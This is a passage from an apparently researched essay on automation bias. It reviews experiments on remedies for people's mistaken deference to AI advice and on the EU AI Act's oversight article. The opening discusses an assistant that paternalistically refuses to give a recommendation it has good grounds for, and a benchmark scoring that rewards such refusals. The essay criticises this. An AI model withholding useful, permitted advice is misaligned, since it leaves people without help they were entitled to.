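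The refusal could be called paternalistic, meaning that it overrides a person's wishes for her own good. She is an adult who has chosen to take advice, as people do from doctors and accountants, and an assistant that withholds its view has decided that she may not. A defender could reply that an assistant has no obligation to make people's decisions, and that she is still free to choose either flat. That reply is convincing if the assistant has no good basis for a view, but here it has one, and withholding it mainly deprives her of useful information.

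The recommendation with a reason and a check gives her an answer and shows her what it depends on. If she turns out to care about something other than money, she can see from the stated reason that the advice may not apply. The reason should be one she gave herself. Under the rating instructions used by Sharma and colleagues, advising someone to take a job because it pays more imposes a value on her, unless she has said that pay is what she cares about.

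This reply takes longer to read, and giving a reason can make bad advice more persuasive. The assistant in Shaw and Nave's puzzles always gave a short justification, and people still followed most of its wrong answers. The check is a better safeguard because it sends her to a document the assistant hasn't seen, but it helps only if the assistant picks the right fact to check. She could object that the check is paternalistic because she didn't ask for it, but this objection is weak, since she already has her answer and can ignore the rest.

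HumanAgencyBench's scoring for important decisions would rank the replies differently. A reply loses 8 of the 10 points if it makes the decision or pushes strongly for one option. The bare answer would score zero, and the recommendation with a check would score at most 2 if the grader judged that it pushed her towards the flat. A careful refusal could score 10. Sturgeon and colleagues base this scoring on the assumption that people should not rely on current assistants for major decisions in a single exchange. That precaution is reasonable for the choice between two operations, but it doesn't suit a choice about rent that depends on one line in a lease.

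The case would be different if she had ten minutes to decide whether to move in with her partner. No document could settle that, and a recommendation would rest on guesses about what she wants and what he is like. The deadline might then be the most useful thing to check, because an agent who wants an answer by five o'clock may well accept one the next morning.

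## What reduces mistaken deference

Telling the tenant to check her lease works because she has the document, two minutes to read it and a reason to care what it says. A doctor who defers to her software may lack one or more of these. She may never learn when the software was wrong because nobody tells her how her patients fared. She may not have formed a view of her own, or may think that someone else is responsible for the decision. She may trust the software too much, or believe that her effort achieves nothing. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

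A remedy should also preserve useful deference. A warning that frightened people into ignoring a system would end overreliance, but people would also lose the system's good advice. The experiments are therefore most informative when they report how people responded to correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

### Pay and feedback

In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people the same kind of puzzles as before, with the same optional assistant. They paid 238 of them 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received no bonus and no feedback.

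| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the assistant's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the assistant's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

(The first two rows cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant.)

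People given the bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as many of the assistant's wrong answers as people without them and accepted slightly more of its right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone, while it lowered the other group's by about 12 points. People with the bonus and feedback had become much better at the puzzles, so their accuracy could fall further. With the assistant available, they averaged 63.3%, about what they scored without it.

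Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with the feedback, so either could have caused the improvement. The difference matters to a hospital because doctors already have strong reasons to be right but often don't find out whether they were. If feedback caused most of the improvement, a weekly list of what happened to each patient might help, although it could not show what would have happened under the other decision.

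The study had no deadline, and a pooled analysis of all three studies suggests that motivation would help less under one. People in a hurry may suspect that an answer is wrong but not have time to find the right one. When the assistant was wrong, people with the bonus and feedback rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 37.1% of the time, and rejected it but still failed about 5% of the time. People with a 30-second limit rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but failed 13.8% of the time.

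### Judging before seeing the advice

Someone who commits to an answer before the advice appears has a view to defend. Agudo and colleagues tested this with a simplified imitation of the screen that Catalan prison officials use. They gave 150 people three criminal cases, each with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating for the last case contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants judged each case themselves and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other half did these two steps in the opposite order.

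On the last case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating reached the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating too. When they confirmed or changed their verdict, 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the rating from the start, a difference that could easily be chance.

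Few people adopted the AI's wrong rating. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The published counts imply that, of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended with the AI's answer, 32 with the right one and 32 with "medium". Many seem to have compromised between the witnesses and the AI. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who judged first were right on all three misleading cases, compared with 29.5% of the others.

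Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did reduce overreliance among participants who treated aliens under time pressure. The task may explain the difference, because someone who has worked through an alien's rules can show that the AI chose the wrong medicine, whereas a juror can't prove that an AI is wrong about a witness.

Reducing overreliance this way also took time. With the timers on, Swaroop and colleagues' participants spent 55 seconds on each alien if they answered first and 41 seconds if they saw the advice first. At those speeds, a person treats about 22 aliens in 20 minutes by answering first and 29 by seeing the advice first. Accuracy, which gives half credit for a second-best medicine, was nearly the same, so a person treats roughly 17 aliens correctly by answering first and 22 by seeing the advice first. Under a deadline, answering first therefore still reduces overreliance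 in each decision, but it leads to fewer correct treatments overall. This approach suits work in which a mistake does far more harm than a delay, which may not be true of an emergency department with six people waiting.

A hospital might reduce this drawback by applying the rule only to people who over-rely on the algorithm. People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that making these people answer before seeing the algorithm's advice improved their accuracy on hard questions.

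Agudo and colleagues propose a larger change, in which the person decides first, the AI checks her decision for possible errors, and a third party settles any disagreement. This keeps her first judgment on the record. But if a doctor's judgment differs from her software's output for 30 patients in 100, as in the earlier example, a colleague has to review all 30.

### Forced pauses

Cognitive forcing functions are steps, such as a checklist or a compulsory wait, that interrupt a quick answer and make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave the right advice for three quarters of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something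 else.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they could see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
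| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses helped people resist wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. The pauses did not significantly change overall accuracy, so people probably did worse on meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

As with the checking formula, whether a pause helps depends on how accurate the system is. In this experiment, a pause raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, a pause would raise overall accuracy only with a system that was right less than about 79% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by two or three points. The threshold is rough because these figures rest on rounded averages,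 but a pause may not help in a hospital with very good software.

People also found the systems with pauses more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust the designs that protected them least. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong on the full task, which included choosing the replacement, though everyone improved by a similar amount on the simpler task of spotting the ingredient.

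Participants had no deadline, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain under time pressure. For a doctor with three minutes per patient, a 30-second wait takes a sixth of her time. Clicking a button takes almost no time, and the experiment found no significant differences among the three designs, but a doctor in a hurry may click it as soon as the page opens. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Someone who dismisses the same warning forty times a night is unlikely to keep reading it.

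### Making people answerable

If people defer because responsibility seems to lie elsewhere, making them answer for the result should help. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives some evidence that people do defer for this reason. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right, but they still followed an average of 3.9 of its 6 wrong instructions. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of the wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But the students were asked about responsibility afterwards, so some may have been explaining their mistakes.

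Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in a 2000 journal article, reported less automation bias when people felt accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result in simulated combat. The 52 students in the study made more identification errors when their decision aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

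Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful people. Imposing accountability probably adds little when professionals already know their mistakes can kill them. The same may be true of doctors, in which case this remedy would be more useful for students in a laboratory than for hospital staff.

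The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. The students who improved were accountable for being right. Accountability to an employer who expects agreement with the algorithm, or to a jury that punishes overriding it more than following it, could increase deference instead. To avoid this, a hospital has to review both wrong overrides and wrong agreement, and treat them alike.

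### Stated uncertainty and explanations

People who trust a system too much might follow it more selectively if it showed how likely each recommendation was to be right. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of patients and her software about 80%. The software labels two thirds of its recommendations "high confidence", and 95% of those are right. It labels the rest "low confidence", and half are right. If she follows the high-confidence recommendations and decides the other cases herself, still getting 70% of them right, she is right about 87% of patients overall. This takes almost no extra time, so it should suit people with a deadline better than a pause does.

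The gain shrinks if the software's confidence is low for the same patients she is unsure about. If she is right about only 55% of that third, overall accuracy falls to about 82%, barely better than following the software every time. The gain also depends on whether the software's confidence is accurate and whether she uses it.

In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who saw a percentage whenever the AI was unsure and those who saw only an explanation. But the people who sorted distorted photographs made good use of shading that showed the AI's confidence, perhaps because feedback after every picture showed them how reliable it was.

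Showing an AI's confidence can also do harm. Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's own confidence can drift towards the AI's stated confidence. A system that states high confidence in wrong answers could therefore make people more confident in their own mistakes, especially if they never learn the outcome.

Explaining an AI's suggestions can increase overreliance on them. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. In their experiment, the explanation listed every ingredient the AI had recognised. When the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates, people could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph. Those who saw the suggestion immediately still found the right ingredient for only 8% of these meals. The explanations didn't prevent these errors, but the experiment can't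 show whether explanations made errors more common, because no group saw suggestions without them.

### Teaching people how systems fail

In a second experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of training. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

| What the training included | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
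| Students must check the aid against the gauges | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and why people over-rely on aids | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training significantly reduced these errors of commission. An order to check, the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and a second crew member who shared responsibility for monitoring did not significantly reduce them. None of the measures reduced errors of omission. Students who had learned about both kinds of error looked more critically at the aid's output, but were no better at noticing when it had failed to alert them.

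The training was only a short spoken explanation immediately before the flights, and the report gives no information on how long its effect lasted. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but wrong recommendations still appeared to mislead them.

Telling people about a model's failures reduces mistaken deference less than letting them experience some. But people who watch a good model make mistakes may abandon it, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, so training that only shows errors could make people rely on the model too little instead of too much. Training would probably work better if it showed where the errors occur. A doctor who learns that the software often fails on patients with pacemakers has a reason to check its results for those patients, but no new reason to check them for anyone else.

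### Practice in which effort works

If repeatedly deferring to algorithms makes people feel helpless, warnings and pauses would be poor remedies, because more time to check won't help someone who thinks checking is useless. Research on helplessness suggests giving people experience of control instead. Such experience protected dogs from later helplessness and helped dogs that were already passive recover.

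For the doctor, comparable practice would mean reading heart traces without the software and finding out soon afterwards whether she was right. She could do this before she starts using the software or in regular sessions afterwards. She should practice on cases where careful reading improves the result. If she practiced on cases where the software is nearly always right and she is not, she would learn, correctly, to leave those cases to the software.

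No experiment appears to have tested whether practice at deciding without the software reduces deference. If a clinician is right for 70% of patients and the software for 80%, deciding 10 of every 100 real cases alone would produce, on average, one more mistake than following the software. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes would avoid that mistake and take only her time.

Separate sessions may also be better than withholding advice during ordinary work. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, some people received advice on only some of the aliens. Without timers, these people over-relied on advice shown before they answered more than people who received advice on every alien. Scarce advice may seem more valuable, or people may welcome the chance to rest. The researchers found no such significant effect with timers.

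An assistant can also build the practice into its help. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, randomly assigning whole classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. The ordinary assistant raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while students who had used the hint version did about as well as that group.

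This is stronger evidence than the comparison of people who asked for hints with people who asked for answers, because the students did not choose which version they used. But the tutor's help was also more accurate, because teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes. The tutor also only avoided the harm, since the large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. Missed practice could again explain the result without any change in beliefs about effort.

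Hints suit someone who is trying to learn, but they are of little use to a doctor who needs an answer in the next three minutes. A hospital would therefore have to reserve them for training.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used to assess welfare claims, rank job applicants or triage emergency patients. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help those people stay aware that they may rely on the system too much.

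Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In 2026, legislators postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Skitka's training experiment is a fairly close test of the clause on awareness. Students who knew about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's research, but those pairs worked side by side. Separate checks should protect better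 if neither person knows what the other decided.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the more basic objection that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such rules expect, and that the rules then make faulty systems look safe. Agudo and colleagues cite Green for the related point that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. If Green is right, Article 14 gives people a job they mostly can't do and exposes them to blame when they fail.

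Some people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, such as the child-welfare call workers in Pennsylvania, who had information that the scores didn't reflect. Their example shows that oversight doesn't always fail, but it offers little reassurance when reviewers have only the information the system used.

Defenders can also say that review does more than catch errors, since a claimant may have a right to human judgment, but a hurried approval does not give her that judgment. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets lead reviewers to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, so an office could train its staff well and still assign them too many cases to apply that training.

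The best reply accepts much of the objection and follows Green's proposal that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch, so a regulator could ask for that figure. An organisation would mix known errors into a test set, give its staff their normal workload, and report how many wrong recommendations they corrected and how many right ones they overturned. The checking formula would then show whether the reviewers improve on the system or merely approve its recommendations. The test would take staff time, and people who know about it may be unusually careful, but it would still identify reviews that catch almost no errors.

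### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus and immediate feedback | Too little motive, or no way to learn from mistakes | Rejection of wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people followed right answers slightly more (Shaw and Nave) | Money, and someone must soon know the right answer |
| Judging first | No view of one's own | Overreliance of 44% instead of 59% under time pressure (Swaroop and colleagues), but no clear benefit once people saw wrong advice (Agudo and colleagues) | About 14 more seconds per decision under time pressure |
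| Forced pause | Quick acceptance | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%, with no clear gain overall (Buçinca and colleagues) | Up to 30 seconds, and some good advice |
| Accountability for accuracy | Diffuse responsibility | Less automation bias among students (Burdick and colleagues), no significant effect on pilots (Mosier and colleagues) | More deference if blame falls mainly on those who override |
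| Stated uncertainty | Misplaced confidence | No significant gain over explanations alone (Buçinca and colleagues) | Little time, but harmful if the system is confident and wrong |
| Teaching about automation bias | Misplaced confidence | 2.59 wrong instructions followed instead of 3.84, but no fewer missed events (Skitka) | A short briefing |
| Practice without the system | No experience of control | Prevented passivity in dogs, but untested on deference | Time, or extra mistakes if the cases are real |
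| Hints instead of answers | Missed practice | Avoided most of a 17% loss in a later exam (Bastani and colleagues) | Slower help, unsuitable for urgent decisions |
| Legal duty of oversight | Organisations that leave reviewers without training or authority | Too early to judge | Staff time, and false reassurance if reviewers catch few errors |
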